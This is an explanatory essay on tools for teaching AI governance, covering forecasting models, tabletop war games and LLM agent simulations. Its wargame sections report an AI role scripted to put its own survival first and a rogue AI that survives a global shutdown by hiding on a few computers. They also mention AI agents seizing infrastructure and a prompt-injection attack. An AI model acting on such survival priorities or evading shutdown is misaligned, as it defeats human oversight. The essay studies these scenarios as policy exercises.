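GATE searches for the spending plan that gives a representative household the most consumption over time, as if one benevolent planner ran the world economy. It doesn't model decisions by companies and investors. The search sometimes fails, so Epoch AI advises users who get a strange result to adjust the settings slightly and see whether the result changes sharply.

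Users can change the returns to research, the upper limits on hardware and software efficiency, the compute that full automation requires, the cost of rapid expansion and many ordinary economic assumptions. They can load low, middle or high values from the published estimates and compare saved runs side by side. Optional parts add investors who are unsure how far automation will go, workers who can't change occupations, and research that also benefits competitors.

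### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project released its model in December 2025 to replace the ones behind *AI 2027*, its scenario from earlier that year. The new version models a feedback loop in the research of a leading AI company. Unlike GATE, it doesn't include the wider economy.

The model starts with METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The forecasters extend the trend in this horizon until it reaches the level they think an AI would need to replace a company's whole coding staff, then estimate how much effective compute such an AI would take. They worried from the start about relying on the trend, partly because METR's tests become much more expensive to build as the tasks get longer.

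Automated coding makes experiments quicker to set up, but somebody still has to choose which experiments to run. The model calls this skill research taste and combines it with the experiments themselves:

research effort = research taste × experiments completed

The number of experiments a company can run depends on coding labour and compute. When coding labour becomes plentiful, compute becomes the bottleneck, and further progress depends more on research taste. Once AI also matches the best human researchers at taste, it can do all of the company's software research.

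After that, two rates decide whether progress speeds up. One is the rate at which AI's research taste improves as effective compute grows, and the other is the rate at which new ideas get harder to find. If taste were the only thing improving, the time that AI takes to double the speed of research would change at each step by this factor:

2^(difficulty ÷ taste − 1)

The forecasters' median values of 0.315 for difficulty and 0.248 for taste give a factor of about 1.2, so if the first doubling takes twelve months, the second takes more than fourteen. If a user raises the taste value to 0.4, the factor falls to 0.86 and the second doubling takes about ten months. As in the capacity-and-limiter model, the ratio of two rates determines the shape of the curve. The values are uncertain here too, and the doublings got faster in 38% of the group's simulations.

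The website puts five sliders first, for the parameters that affect the forecast most, and keeps the others in an advanced section. Users who doubt that time horizons will grow ever faster can select a steady exponential trend or a slower one. METR counts 33 parameters in all, and the simpler model with eight was its answer to that complexity. Its main equation is short enough to print:

growth rate of software = (human researchers ÷ share of work not automated)^α × compute^ζ ÷ software^β

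With α = 0.2 and ζ = 0.7, both within METR's ranges, raising automation from 50% to 90% multiplies each researcher's effective labour by five but raises the growth rate by only 38%. Doubling the compute raises it by 62%. This may surprise readers who think of automated research mainly as extra labour.

In January 2026 the AI Futures Project corrected an error in its charts, and the correction made its forecasts slightly slower. By May its home page also showed the team's own probabilities for when AI will fully automate software engineering, and the timelines of five plans from a later publication, *AI 2040*.

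### Policies and parameters

Governments can choose few of these settings. They can't control how quickly ideas get harder to find, for example. The GATE model comes closest to letting users test policies. *GATE* suggests using the setting for research benefits to represent a subsidy or a tax, and says that users can test caps on large training runs and taxes on hardware. But its tables of compute settings cover starting amounts, costs and physical limits, and don't include a legal cap. The physical limit is a poor substitute, because its lowest value is more than eight million times the compute that the model assigns to running AI in 2025.

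A user who knows how can still translate a policy into a parameter. For example, a 25% tax on chips means a dollar buys 20% less compute, so she can lower the starting hardware efficiency from 10¹⁸ to 8 × 10¹⁷ calculations per dollar per year.

| Setting | Model | Policy it could represent |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of compute | AI Futures Model | Chip limit or export control |
| Compute per dollar | GATE | Tax on chips |
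| Share of research benefits that investors count | GATE | Research subsidy or tax |
| Whether displaced workers can change occupations | GATE | Retraining, roughly |
| Compute needed for full automation | Takeoff model, GATE | None |
| How quickly AI's research taste improves | AI Futures Model | None |
| How quickly software gets harder to improve | All three | None |

Policies can turn out weaker than expected when translated into a model's inputs. Suppose a subsidy doubles worldwide spending on software research. With GATE's default exponent of 0.14, the growth rate of software efficiency rises by about a tenth, from 70% a year to 77%. A tax that halved the spending would lower it to about 64%. A legislator who doubts the exponent can still see that the effect of her research subsidy depends on it.

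### How much time a chip limit gains

An illustrative example shows what all three models imply about limits on hardware. Suppose the compute that goes into training grows fourfold a year and better algorithms triple what each calculation achieves. Effective compute then grows twelvefold a year. The time it takes to grow 1,000-fold is

years = log 1,000 ÷ log (hardware growth × algorithm growth)

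which comes to about 2.8 years. Now suppose a chip limit cuts hardware growth to twofold. Effective compute grows sixfold a year, and the same increase takes about 3.9 years.

A limit that halves hardware growth adds only about a year to the wait for a 1,000-fold increase, though many people would expect it to double the wait. A 1,000-fold increase is about ten doublings. Without the limit, hardware supplies two doublings a year and algorithms about 1.6, for a total of 3.6. The limit applies only to chips, so it removes one hardware doubling a year while algorithms keep improving. The total falls to 2.6, which slows progress by a little over a quarter.

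| Case | Hardware growth per year | Algorithm growth per year | Years to 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 4x | 3x | 2.8 |
| Chip limit | 2x | 3x | 3.9 |
| Chip limit that also slows algorithms | 2x | 2x | 5.0 |
| No hardware growth at all | 1x | 3x | 6.3 |
| METR's growth rates | 2.6x | 5x | 2.7 |
| METR's rates with hardware growth halved | 1.3x | 5x | 3.7 |

The delay is still about a year with METR's growth rates, which put more weight on software. For a millionfold increase, however, the same limit adds a little over two years, because it applies for twice as long. A one-off loss causes a much shorter delay. A country that loses half its chips once and then resumes fourfold growth falls behind by just over three months.

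The third row of the table is where the playgrounds improve on a pocket calculator. Researchers need chips for their experiments, so a chip limit also slows the search for better algorithms. After one year of the limit, a company has half the compute it would otherwise have. In METR's equation, with ζ at 0.7, that cuts the growth rate of software by more than a third and reduces the yearly gain from algorithms from threefold to roughly twofold. If the gain is twofold from the start, the delay is about 2.2 years, twice the first estimate. A user who sets the hardware and algorithm sliders independently will therefore underestimate the delay.

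### Rivals, enforcement and politics

None of the three models includes a rival government. Suppose the target of the chip limit builds its own factories and returns to fourfold growth after two years. The limit has then set it back two doublings, and the delay shrinks to under seven months. The user has to supply the two-year figure herself, because the models don't predict how a rival will respond. GATE has no competing companies either, and the GATE paper acknowledges that the model can't represent a company that holds back a product or rushes it out to beat a competitor.

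The models also assume perfect enforcement. If smuggling lets hardware grow threefold a year instead of twofold, the limit delays the 1,000-fold increase by about four months. The models leave out politics entirely. In the model for pausing AI, harm leads to public grievance and grievance leads to regulation, whereas in GATE half the economy can be automated without any political response. The GATE paper mentions rules that protect occupations such as lawyers and judges, but as a possible addition to a later version.

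For teaching a tradeoff, the models' worst omission is probably harm. GATE's planner values only consumption. Unless the user switches on the optional parts, a cap on training can never improve the outcome, because the planner already makes the best choice by that standard without one. The AI Futures Model calculates when AI will reach various abilities but doesn't put a value on reaching them later. The aide can learn that a limit delays AI by a year, but not what safety researchers could do with the year or how much harm it would prevent.

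The builders mainly reply that they never meant the results as predictions of what will happen. Epoch AI calls GATE's output conditional forecasts and recommends it for broad patterns, with much less confidence in the numbers. It also describes the default run's immediate commitment of 20% of world output to AI as unrealistic. The technical paper explains that the model uses an imaginary planner because any particular account of competition between AI companies would have been somewhat arbitrary.

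Forecasters at the AI Futures Project use their own judgement to adjust their model's output. Eli Lifland moved his median date for automated coding from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for undiscovered mistakes and possible data shortages. Daniel Kokotajlo kept the model's median but widened the range around it, and he writes that he trusts no other single method more than the model. Professional forecasters can make these adjustments because they know what the model leaves out. A legislative aide would have much less to go on when adjusting a forecast for Chinese industrial policy, smuggling and a divided Congress.

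## The case for role-play among human players

The success of a chip limit or a slowdown depends largely on how other governments and companies respond to the policy and to each other. Someone who tests a chip limit with a forecasting model has to guess how China will respond. Designers of tabletop exercises think that guess is the hardest part of AI governance, and that people facing each other across a table can make it better than one person at a screen.

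A simulator built on equations can include rivals. In the simplest version, two countries each choose whether to race or slow down, and a table gives the result of each combination. Suppose each country gains 3 points if both slow down and 1 if both race, while a country that races against a slower rival gains 4 and leaves the rival with nothing. Racing scores higher whatever the other side does, so both race and end up with 1 point instead of 3. The table captures a real problem, but it includes only the moves its designer listed in advance. In a role-play, someone playing the Chinese president can make moves that aren't in the table, such as stealing the American model, offering to share safety research or blockading Taiwan, and whoever plays the American president must respond.

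Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2020) argue in *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* that role-play suits problems in which the outcome depends on several parties, nobody knows all the options, and the parties are in conflict. They cite research by Green, Graefe and Armstrong on predicting what the parties to a conflict will decide. Both experts and novices predicted badly when they only imagined themselves in the other person's position. Groups who took the roles and interacted with one another came much closer to the real decisions. This is a reason to take the decisions role-players make seriously, although the conflicts did not involve AI, and the finding concerns prediction, so it can't show that players learn anything.

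### How Intelligence Rising works

Intelligence Rising grew out of free-form role-plays that researchers at Cambridge and Oxford began in 2017. Four teams, usually of two or three people, play the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies, such as Alphabet and Tencent. In the version that Avin and colleagues describe, each government team has a president and a defence chief, and each company team has a chief executive and the head of its AI laboratory.

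Each turn covers about two years. The teams negotiate, then commit to their moves without knowing what the others have chosen, and the facilitator works out all the consequences at once. A team gets only two policy actions per turn, which it invents and describes in plain words. If the American president uses one action on trying to win the next election, only one remains for that turn.

Each team also divides its research capacity among projects on a technology tree, a chart of which inventions make which others possible. The online version has one branch for language models and another for systems that learn by trial and error in increasingly complex settings. New products bring a team money or power, but they also create "concerns", harms that someone must spend an action to reduce. The top level of the tree is radically transformative AI, whose effect on society the designers compare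 to that of farming and the steam engine. The facilitator tracks each team's budget and its military, cyber and soft power (influence by persuasion), along with global stability, which starts at 7 out of 10.

Dice rolls determine whether research succeeds. In the 2020 version, a team rolls one die for each unit of AI talent it assigns to a project. For example, if a project succeeded when any die showed a six, three units would give it a 42% chance and six units would give it 67%. Units assigned to a safety project can't be used in the race, which is the tradeoff the designers want players to feel.

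Teams can keep their research or policy actions secret, and the facilitator then tells only them what happened. A company can sign a treaty against advancing the most capable systems and continue doing so in private. If the other teams suspect this, they can use their cyber power to find out or steal the results.

A team that reaches the top of the tree can deploy its system, and another roll decides whether the system is safe. The odds depend partly on the safety research the players have done. When several teams get there together, each rolls separately, and one unsafe system ruins the ending for everybody, including teams whose own systems are safe. If each system has an 80% chance of being safe, all of them are safe 64% of the time with two teams and 51% of the time with three.

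In the debrief, the facilitator reveals the secrets. Players judge how well they served their role's goals, discuss what surprised them and record any disagreement with the facilitator's rulings. The state senator's aide, playing the American president, might have used an action to pass the compute threshold from her bill and then watched Alphabet fall behind. She could then learn that Alphabet had made its largest project secret in the same turn, and ask the player responsible why, which she couldn't do in a playground.

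### What the facilitators took from 43 games

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports what three facilitators concluded from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. The games took almost 200 hours in total, or about four and a half hours each.

Their most striking observation is that no team ever delayed deploying a radically transformative system because of immediate safety worries, although the facilitator explicitly offered that choice in almost every game. Many of these players knew the risks well, and those playing companies had often spent earlier turns lecturing governments about them, so ignorance can't explain the result. The format might, because the choice comes in the last fifteen minutes of a long game, when players have no future in the game to protect and probably want to see the outcome.

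Races also tended to end in attacks. In quite a few games the bloc that was behind, usually China with its company or the United States with one of its own, tried to stop the leader by cyberattack or military force, and a few games ended in nuclear war or something close to it. In about a third of the more recent games, the Chinese team moved against Taiwan, mainly to get its chip factories. Losing those chips slowed AI development but didn't stop it, much as one would expect from calculating the effect of a chip limit. Few games produced agreements to slow down or to develop the technology jointly, and at least one party usually broke those agreements. In the games that ended best, the players recognised the danger early, built trust over several turns, agreed on serious verification and sometimes paused before the top level. Even then, the facilitator usually had to roll dice to decide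 whether the AI was safe.

Some of the patterns the facilitators report follow from the rules. Companies outpace governments in most games because the designers built the game so that this happens unless governments act early. China nationalises its companies more easily than the United States does because an American attempt has to pass extra checks, which represent opposition in Congress or a court challenge. The players' refusal to delay deployment is better evidence because the rules left them free to choose otherwise.

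The players were an unusual group too. At least 39 of the 43 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so, and five took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI. Universities, student groups, think tanks, AI companies and insurers hosted most of the others. Most players came from Europe and North America, and the facilitators noticed that even Americans had trouble switching from playing a president of one party to playing one of the other. Another of their findings, that the Chinese government is at least as careful about safety as the American one, therefore calls for caution, because it describes how mostly Western players imagine Beijing.

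Alexander Saeri, a co-author who had not run the games, led the process for collecting the lessons. He prepared a reminder for each facilitator from the forms they had filled in after their own games. Each facilitator then listed what decision-makers need to know about AI in the next ten years, which storylines kept recurring, and how running the game had changed their own views. The three compared notes only after making these lists, then grouped the notes and agreed on labels.

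The facilitators sensibly wrote their lists separately, so that whoever spoke first could not shape the others' memories. But they had filled in forms for only 17 of the 43 games. For the rest they relied on memory and a few reports to clients, and after four years people remember a nuclear exchange better than a dull treaty. They had also been swapping lessons throughout, so a pattern named by all three is weaker evidence than three independent observations would be. Most of the results are given as "often" or "in most games", without counts.

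Gruetzemacher and colleagues also believe that the game changes players. They describe people leaving with more humility about planning, more respect for cybersecurity and a stronger sense that AI could transform society. They call these "facilitator impressions" and say that a study using surveys and interviews would follow. Their caution is justified, because facilitators hear what players say just after an exciting game and have no record of what they thought before it. Some players will already have agreed with the game's message, and others may be polite. The three facilitators also designed the game and took fees for some sessions.

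The facilitators are more reliable when they describe the game's effect on themselves. They say years of running it made them much more afraid that an AI race could lead to war, and more willing to accept a Chinese victory in the race if an agreement protected the independence of Western states. But these three people ran 15 to 20 games each, and a legislator will probably play only once.

### One afternoon as the AI

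The AI Futures Project runs an exercise based on *AI 2027*, its scenario of very fast AI progress. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler describes an afternoon session of the exercise with about a dozen players around a conference table. Adler played the AI, and the players acting as the American president and his chief of staff sat opposite him. Another man played the entire AI safety community.

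Each round lasted 30 minutes and covered a few months. The AI became more capable in every round at a preset pace taken from *AI 2027*, whereas in Intelligence Rising the teams' research choices and dice determine the pace. The players decided how to respond, each pursuing the goals of a character.

Before the first round, Adler rolled dice to set the AI's values. The roll reflects the organisers' view that nobody yet knows how to make an AI system behave as its developers intend, and that the first powerful systems may or may not share human values. Adler's roll went badly. His AI was not malicious, but he was to put its survival first if that conflicted with what was right for humanity.

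From then on Adler had to ask which plans would work for a system in that position. This is useful for anyone who writes safety rules, because it makes them look for gaps that officials would rather not find. Adler points out that the AI was supposed to become far more intelligent than he is, so his plans were probably worse than anything it would think of. A human player can show that some defences fail, but a defence that holds against a human may still be weak.

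*Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* gives a participant's account of how a different exercise based on *AI 2027*, held in Washington, ended. The AI went rogue so obviously that the players, who included former senior officials, got every server in the world unplugged. They still lost because the shutdown took a few months, and by then the AI was hiding on a few computers.

The ending counted as a defeat because, when the players reviewed their position, most agreed that an AI with hardly any computing power would still outmanoeuvre everyone else and regain power. Somebody who thinks such an AI is weak would have called the same ending a victory. The exercise turned a vague worry about rogue AI into a specific disagreement about how much an AI can do with a few computers. It could not settle that disagreement, and a player who deferred to the experts in the room might not have noticed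 it.

### Officials and members of Congress

RAND's exercises are shorter and have more realistic settings. In its Day After AGI series, players form the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president on security. The facilitator plays the national security adviser, and staff papers suggest courses of action. Players need no preparation. RAND ran one scenario, called Robot Insurgency, four times over two months starting in spring 2025.

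In the first turn, a cyberattack takes over vehicles, drones, robots and the controls of water and power systems, and kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack, have spread through networks around the world and are seizing factories. The facilitator then asks the players to look back at what they recommended in the first turn.

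That look back matters because the reasonable responses to each possible cause contradict one another. Players thought that if China had launched the attack, it was an act of war, and the United States should prepare for a Chinese move in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had done it, the United States would want a broad coalition that included China. If an AI had escaped control, the two governments would need to lock down networks together within days. A player who recommended mobilising against China in the first turn might need its help in the second.

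Players in all four runs therefore wanted a faster way to find out who was behind an attack. They also looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating suspect data centres and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure. They wanted to switch off particular machines without switching off everything, and realised that the government couldn't do this without the companies that make and run the machines, some of which are abroad.

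RAND counted 17 current or former officials among the 50 players in the four groups, and 11 of those officials played in the same run. The other 33 players were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. RAND designed the exercise to find out what the government should prepare, so its report sorts the discussion into issues, capabilities and plans. The report is valuable for that purpose, but a teacher would also want to know which players changed their advice, and why.

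RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* describes three sessions in which a government had publicly backed and funded the developer of a problematic model. Acting against the company meant admitting a failure and turning on a national champion. Then a competitor released an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards, and the government lost whatever control it had gained in the first turn. An official who has spent an hour negotiating with one company is likely to remember that loss better than a warning in a briefing paper.

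Serving legislators and staff took part in the CSIS war game of July 2026. Defense One's *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* names the Republicans Eli Crane, Michael Guest and Michael McCaul and the Democrats Shri Thanedar and Pablo José Hernández as participants. In the scenario, set in the summer of 2027, China holds a huge military exercise around Taiwan that might be intimidation, a blockade or the start of an invasion. Hackers then attack the American ports, railways and airports that the armed forces would need.

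The members had to decide which networks to defend first, how closely to work with the companies that own them, and whether moving forces would deter China or make things worse. Stolen passwords, interference with logistics software and an AI-assisted misinformation campaign complicated the choices. The last attack was a prompt injection, in which an attacker tricks an AI system into following malicious instructions. Reporters had to leave before play began so that members could speak freely. Neither the press coverage nor the committee's statement includes the members' decisions.

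McCaul concluded that it was time "to gain a decisive American lead in the AI race", according to the House Committee on Homeland Security. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising drew almost the opposite lesson from their games, where the prospect of a decisive lead often provoked an attack from the losing side. McCaul may well have held his view for years, so his remark is poor evidence of what the game taught him. But the game was unlikely to challenge that view. An AI agent carried out the Chinese attacks while the members played the American side, so no human player had to decide how Beijing would respond to a decisive American lead.

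The argument that role-play captures how rivals react therefore applies fully only when people play the rivals. In the RAND and CSIS exercises, the participants play officials on one side who disagree about what to do. Legislators can learn from these disagreements too, since much of policymaking consists of them, but they are responding to an opponent that a designer or programmer imagined.

### Cheaper games

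Classroom and government games show how much of this is possible on a small budget. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Regulating AI* needs a briefing, a room and a teacher. Students argue over three policy options, so they have to defend a position and hear its drawbacks from classmates. But the options come from the briefing, and nobody plays a foreign government or a company looking for a way around the rule.

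Policy labs are government teams that bring design methods to policymaking, and some, including Britain's Policy Lab, also use games. The EU Policy Lab, in the European Commission's research service, has a board game called the Scenario Exploration System. Players representing policymakers, business and civil society pursue long-term goals under contrasting futures, and one player judges their moves on behalf of the public. The game is not specific to AI and can deal with almost any policy area. Its players react to one another, as they do in Intelligence Rising, but this game doesn't need a facilitator who can rule on whether a stolen model would work.

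| Exercise | Players | Who plays the rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Rising | Mostly AI specialists, students and think-tank staff | Other players |
| AI Futures Project exercise | People with experience in fields such as AI and national security | Other players, one of them as the AI |
| RAND's Robot Insurgency | Current and former officials, analysts | Nobody: the scenario is fixed |
| CSIS war game | Members of Congress and their staff | An AI agent |
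| *Regulating AI* | Students | Nobody |
| Scenario Exploration System | Officials and other interested people | Other players |

The cheap versions may be enough for the aide's committee if the purpose is to get members talking about the options. They are less useful for finding out how companies would evade the compute threshold, because somebody has to play the companies and know enough about AI to evade it convincingly.

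### Rulings, luck and empty seats

Critics mainly complain that the facilitator decides what is plausible. In a role-play with open-ended actions, a president's proposal for an AI treaty succeeds if the facilitator thinks it would. Avin and colleagues concede that results in their early games depended heavily on the facilitator's "world model". They answer that facilitators keep up with the research, that fixed rules for technology now replace some of their judgements, and that players can contest rulings in the debrief. Some professional war games appoint separate adjudicators, which takes more people and money.

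These answers are only partial. Fixed rules shift the judgement from the facilitator to whoever designed the technology tree, and players in a half-day game can't test another tree the way GATE users can test another parameter. The designers deliberately made AI progress faster in the game than they expected it to be in reality, partly to startle players, and they tell players so in the debrief. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that the real pace turned out to be closer to the game's than to their own estimates. That is some evidence in the tree's favour, though an exaggerated pace could also have matched reality by luck. Players have one advantage over people at a screen, which is that they can ask the facilitator to explain a ruling and argue about it while everyone listens.

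Results also vary from group to group. One group's game may end in a treaty and another's in war, and each group may leave convinced that its own ending was the likely one. A few more runs don't solve this, because if three out of four groups choose the same response, the true share of groups that would choose it could be anywhere from about a fifth to nearly all. RAND also made small changes to its scenario between runs.

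Practitioners reply that the variety is intentional, because role-play is supposed to turn up unlikely events that would matter. Avin and colleagues advise players that about one in ten of their actions should be something they think has a 10% chance of happening. This is a good defence of role-play as a way to explore the future, but when role-play is used for teaching, the facilitator should also tell players how other groups' games ended. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising can do that after 43 games, but someone running a new scenario for the first time can't.

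Role-play games also reach few people. A typical game of Intelligence Rising has 8 to 12 players, so even with the larger conference sessions, the 43 games probably reached well under a thousand people in almost four years. The climate simulators En-ROADS and C-ROADS have reached more than 472,000. The designers of Intelligence Rising have tried to widen access by training more facilitators since 2023 and by running games online, eight of them entirely, but they found that online players were less inventive and more often distracted by email. RAND has responded to the problem of access with a session short enough for busy officials, and some legislators have taken part in the CSIS game. A tabletop exercise for five members of Congress could matter more than a website with thousands of visitors, if those members learn something and use it.

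Others would rather run these exercises on a computer than in a conference room. *Rehearsing the Future* describes a simulated election crisis built by a group that included one person who had played in exercises on pandemics and AI. The group chose a digital format partly because its members were tired of writing cards and rules by hand, and they hope such versions will reach wider communities. A digital exercise can run at any hour and repeat the same scenario exactly, but if software also plays the rivals, their reactions are again only as good as the model behind them.

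## The case for simulated populations of AI agents

The AI agent that attacked American infrastructure in the CSIS war game took the role of a single opponent. Researchers can also use language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to simulate hundreds or thousands of people at once. Each simulated person, or agent, is the same model given a different character description. A policymaker can try a rule on all of them, watch how they behave and question them afterwards.

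Policies often fail because people misread a notice, copy their neighbours or find a loophole. Older simulations of crowds and markets, known as agent-based models, struggle to capture this because their simulated people follow fixed rules, so somebody has to think of a loophole before the program can include it. A language model can read the text of a policy and respond in words, so it may react in a way that nobody programmed.

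### From personas to a rerun

Suppose the state senator's aide wants to know how companies would react to her compute threshold. She, or more likely a technician working with her, first writes personas for the agents. One agent runs a company of forty people that plans a training run of 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and has money for eight more months. Another is a lawyer at a large developer, and a third is a state inspector with too many files to review. A program can then generate hundreds of variations on these personas.

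The rules of interaction come next, and they set who can talk to whom and what each agent can see. Here the companies can talk to each other, and the inspectors see only the reports that companies file. Every agent then receives the text of the bill. In each round, the language model receives an agent's persona, recent experiences and options, and returns a decision with a reason. Ordinary software tracks money, dates and computing power.

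The program records what the agents do. Perhaps 12 of 200 companies split one large training run into two smaller ones to stay under the threshold. The aide adds a clause that counts related runs as one and restarts the simulation from the day the bill passed. If only five companies split their runs this time, the clause may have worked. But a language model can answer the same question differently each time, so she has to simulate each version of the bill several times. If the original bill produces from 6 to 14 splits, a single simulation with five is weak evidence that the clause worked.

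She can also ask an agent why it split its run, and the answer might reveal a weakness in the drafting. But the model composes that answer when she asks, and the reason it gives may not be what produced the decision.

### Planning an evacuation

The fullest account of officials using such a simulator comes from emergency planning, so it is evidence about the method but not about AI governance. *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (Li, Das and Shirado, 2025) describes 16 months of work with five university officials responsible for emergencies and crisis communication.

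The first version had 100 agents playing students who reacted online to a lockdown message. The officials worried about rumours in emergencies but didn't trust the simulation, because real rumours spread in private chats they couldn't see, so they had nothing to compare it with. The researchers switched to simulating the graduation ceremony, which takes place in public every year. When the officials saw a version with 500 agents, they noticed what was missing, including wheelchair users, narrow aisles and the volunteers who direct the crowd. Once the model had 3,000 agents and the real layout of the stadium, the officials started to use it in their reasoning. They saw that crowds collided well before they reached the exits, and they used recordings to train volunteers for the 2025 ceremony.

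The researchers then watched the real ceremony. More than half the people there were relatives and friends, and the worst crowding came from students looking for their families. The simulation had left families out, so the final version added them, with nearly 13,000 agents in all. The officials judged that an ordinary exit now looked like the real one, which took about 20 minutes. This is weaker confirmation than it sounds, because the researchers had corrected the model after watching the same event.

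They used that version to compare changes to the evacuation plan. In a severe-weather scenario, opening an unused exit in the northwest corner cut the time it took 80% of the crowd to leave by 23%. Moving the volunteers around, one of the officials' main ideas, made little difference.

The officials adopted proposals to train volunteers to guide distant groups as well as nearby ones and to write separate procedures for different kinds of emergency. The new exit went to a feasibility review. Police take command in a bomb threat or a shooting, so the officials had limited power to change the response in those cases. Li and colleagues conclude that the simulator was most useful for decisions within the officials' own authority, such as training and internal procedures. The simulation still helped people discuss changes that needed someone else's approval, but it was harder to act on.

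That finding comes from one university, but if it holds more widely it is awkward for legislators. The aide's senator can vote on the number in the bill, but he can't decide how the agency staffs its inspections or what companies do next. An agency planning how to handle incident reports would probably get more from a simulator of this kind than the committee that created the agency. Li and colleagues also think such simulations work best where officials can observe a recurring baseline, and they name national security strategy and online misinformation as poor fits. A compute threshold looks like a poor fit too, because companies don't evade one at a regular event that officials can observe.

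### Officials at the controls

In the design study, the officials mostly watched replays and comparisons. *WhatIf* (Li, Shirado and colleagues, 2026) instead let five emergency officials from one university team control a similar evacuation simulation with 12,278 agents. The program calls the language model for an agent only when something changes for that agent, such as a new announcement or a nearby fire, and ordinary software moves everybody else. As a result, most rounds take about a second, which is fast enough for a meeting.

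A user can place police, block an exit, rewrite an announcement or type a request in plain language. Clicking on an agent shows its persona and reasons, and the user can interview it. The user can also return to any earlier moment and fork the simulation, starting a second version with a different decision.

Each official spent 30 minutes on a guided tornado scenario and 45 minutes working alone on a shooting scenario. Three of them then worked on the shooting scenario together for 40 minutes. In the solo sessions, the five officials ran 14 simulations and made 259 changes, but they opened only 32 agents' records and held three interviews. They made about seven changes for each time they looked at an agent. One official said there was so much to do that it was easy to forget the inspection features. This matters for teaching because the agents' reasons distinguish such a tool from a moving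 line on a graph.

The most useful discovery was that only one exit had a ramp, so in some evacuations the agents who couldn't use stairs crossed the whole stadium with a gunman inside. The team had not raised this in its earlier tabletop exercises. Although nobody had noticed it, the problem was visible on a plan of the stadium, so the officials could confirm it without trusting that the agents thought like real people.

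The agents' psychology was the weak part. During the simulated shooting, they gathered in orderly groups instead of scattering. One official interviewed some of them and worked out that they were waiting for their group to agree before moving. Another noticed that agents gave very similar answers. The researchers ran no comparison group, so they can't say whether the same officials would have done as well with a map and a facilitator.

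The orderly crowd also casts doubt on an argument from the design study, in which officials checked the simulation against an ordinary exit and then also trusted it for emergencies that nobody could check. Real people are orderly in an ordinary exit, so a model that makes everybody calm would pass that check but simulate a shooting wrongly. *WhatIf* used a smaller model and gave each agent a short memory to keep the program fast, and a slower version might do better.

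### Searching two billion policy packages

*Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* concerns AI governance but simulates hardly any population. The language model plays one part, an average member of the public who reads a story and rates how bad it is. The researchers built a genetic algorithm around these ratings to search for combinations of policies.

They studied three harms from generative AI in the media: political manipulation, unemployment and sensationalism. For each harm they had three short stories set in the United States about five years ahead, and a list of remedies that ordinary people had suggested, such as requiring news publishers to disclose their use of AI. The list for political manipulation has 31 remedies, which makes 2³¹, or just over two billion, possible packages. For each package it tries, the program has a language model rewrite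 the stories as if the package were in force. A model then rates how severe and how widespread the harm is before and after. The package's score is

score = α × fall in harm − β × cost + γ × public support

with each quantity first put on a common scale. The four researchers estimated the costs themselves, and members of the public had rated how much they agreed with each remedy and how urgent it was. The weights α, β and γ are the levers, so a user who cares mostly about cost can raise β and see which package wins.

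| What the score counts | Average number of remedies chosen | Average fall in severity (five-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Harm, cost and support equally | 1 | 1.28 |
| Harm and cost equally | 3 | 1.67 |
| Harm and support equally | 7 | 1.73 |
| Harm only | 11 | 1.76 |

One remedy achieves almost three quarters of what eleven achieve, and three achieve 95%. This would help a legislature with limited time, but the figure for one remedy is hard to believe. For political manipulation under equal weights, the winning package was a single rule requiring technology companies to be transparent about how they collect and use data. A more likely explanation is that a language model told to rewrite a story with a policy in force writes a milder story whatever the policy is, which leaves little harm for the other remedies to remove.

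The researchers compared the model's ratings of 18 stories with those of 109 people. The correlation was 0.79 for severity and 0.71 for how widespread the harm was, where 1 is a perfect match. This is good evidence that the model can predict people's average rating of a story, though individual raters agreed with one another very little. The researchers say they measured only perceived harm reduction, so the results are not evidence that the policy would do what the story describes.

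The exercise shows how weights affect the choice of remedies. When the score ignored cost, two thirds of the searches chose at least one remedy that a researcher had marked as legally or technically impossible. But a policymaker couldn't learn this by adjusting the weights in a meeting, since each search took a couple of days and cost $60 to $180. The researchers tested the method themselves, without policymakers.

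### Right direction, wrong size

A more direct way to check simulated people is to put them through an experiment that real people have already done. Sreedhar, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Cooperative Prosocial Behavior with Multi-Agent LLMs*, used the public goods game, a standard test of cooperation with no connection to AI governance. Each of four players gets $20 and decides how much to put into a common pool. The organisers multiply the pool by 1.6 and divide it equally, so each player gets back 40 cents for every dollar anyone puts in. If everyone gives everything, each player ends up with $32, but a player who gives nothing while the others give everything ends up with $44.

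People give more of their money when others can see what they give, by about 6 percentage points across many experiments. The simulated players gave about 35% in private and 60% in public. This 25-point increase is in the right direction but about four times as large as the increase seen in people.

The agents also exaggerated the effect of the game's name. Real players gave 60% on average when the organisers called it the Teamwork Game and 40% when they called it the Taxation Game. In the first round of a longer version, the agents gave 75% and 30%. That gap is a little over twice the human one. The amount of exaggeration therefore differs from one effect to another, and a user can't correct for it by dividing every result by four.

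Sreedhar and colleagues argue that simulations which get the direction of an effect right can still help policymakers anticipate what a policy will do. This is true when the direction is in doubt, but often policymakers already know the direction and need to know the size of the effect. Suppose a committee is considering a rule that AI developers publish their safety tests, and the rule is worth adopting only if it persuades at least another 10% of developers to test properly. If the simulation shows a gain of 25 percentage points and the true gain is 6, the committee will pass a rule it should have rejected, even though the simulation got the direction right.

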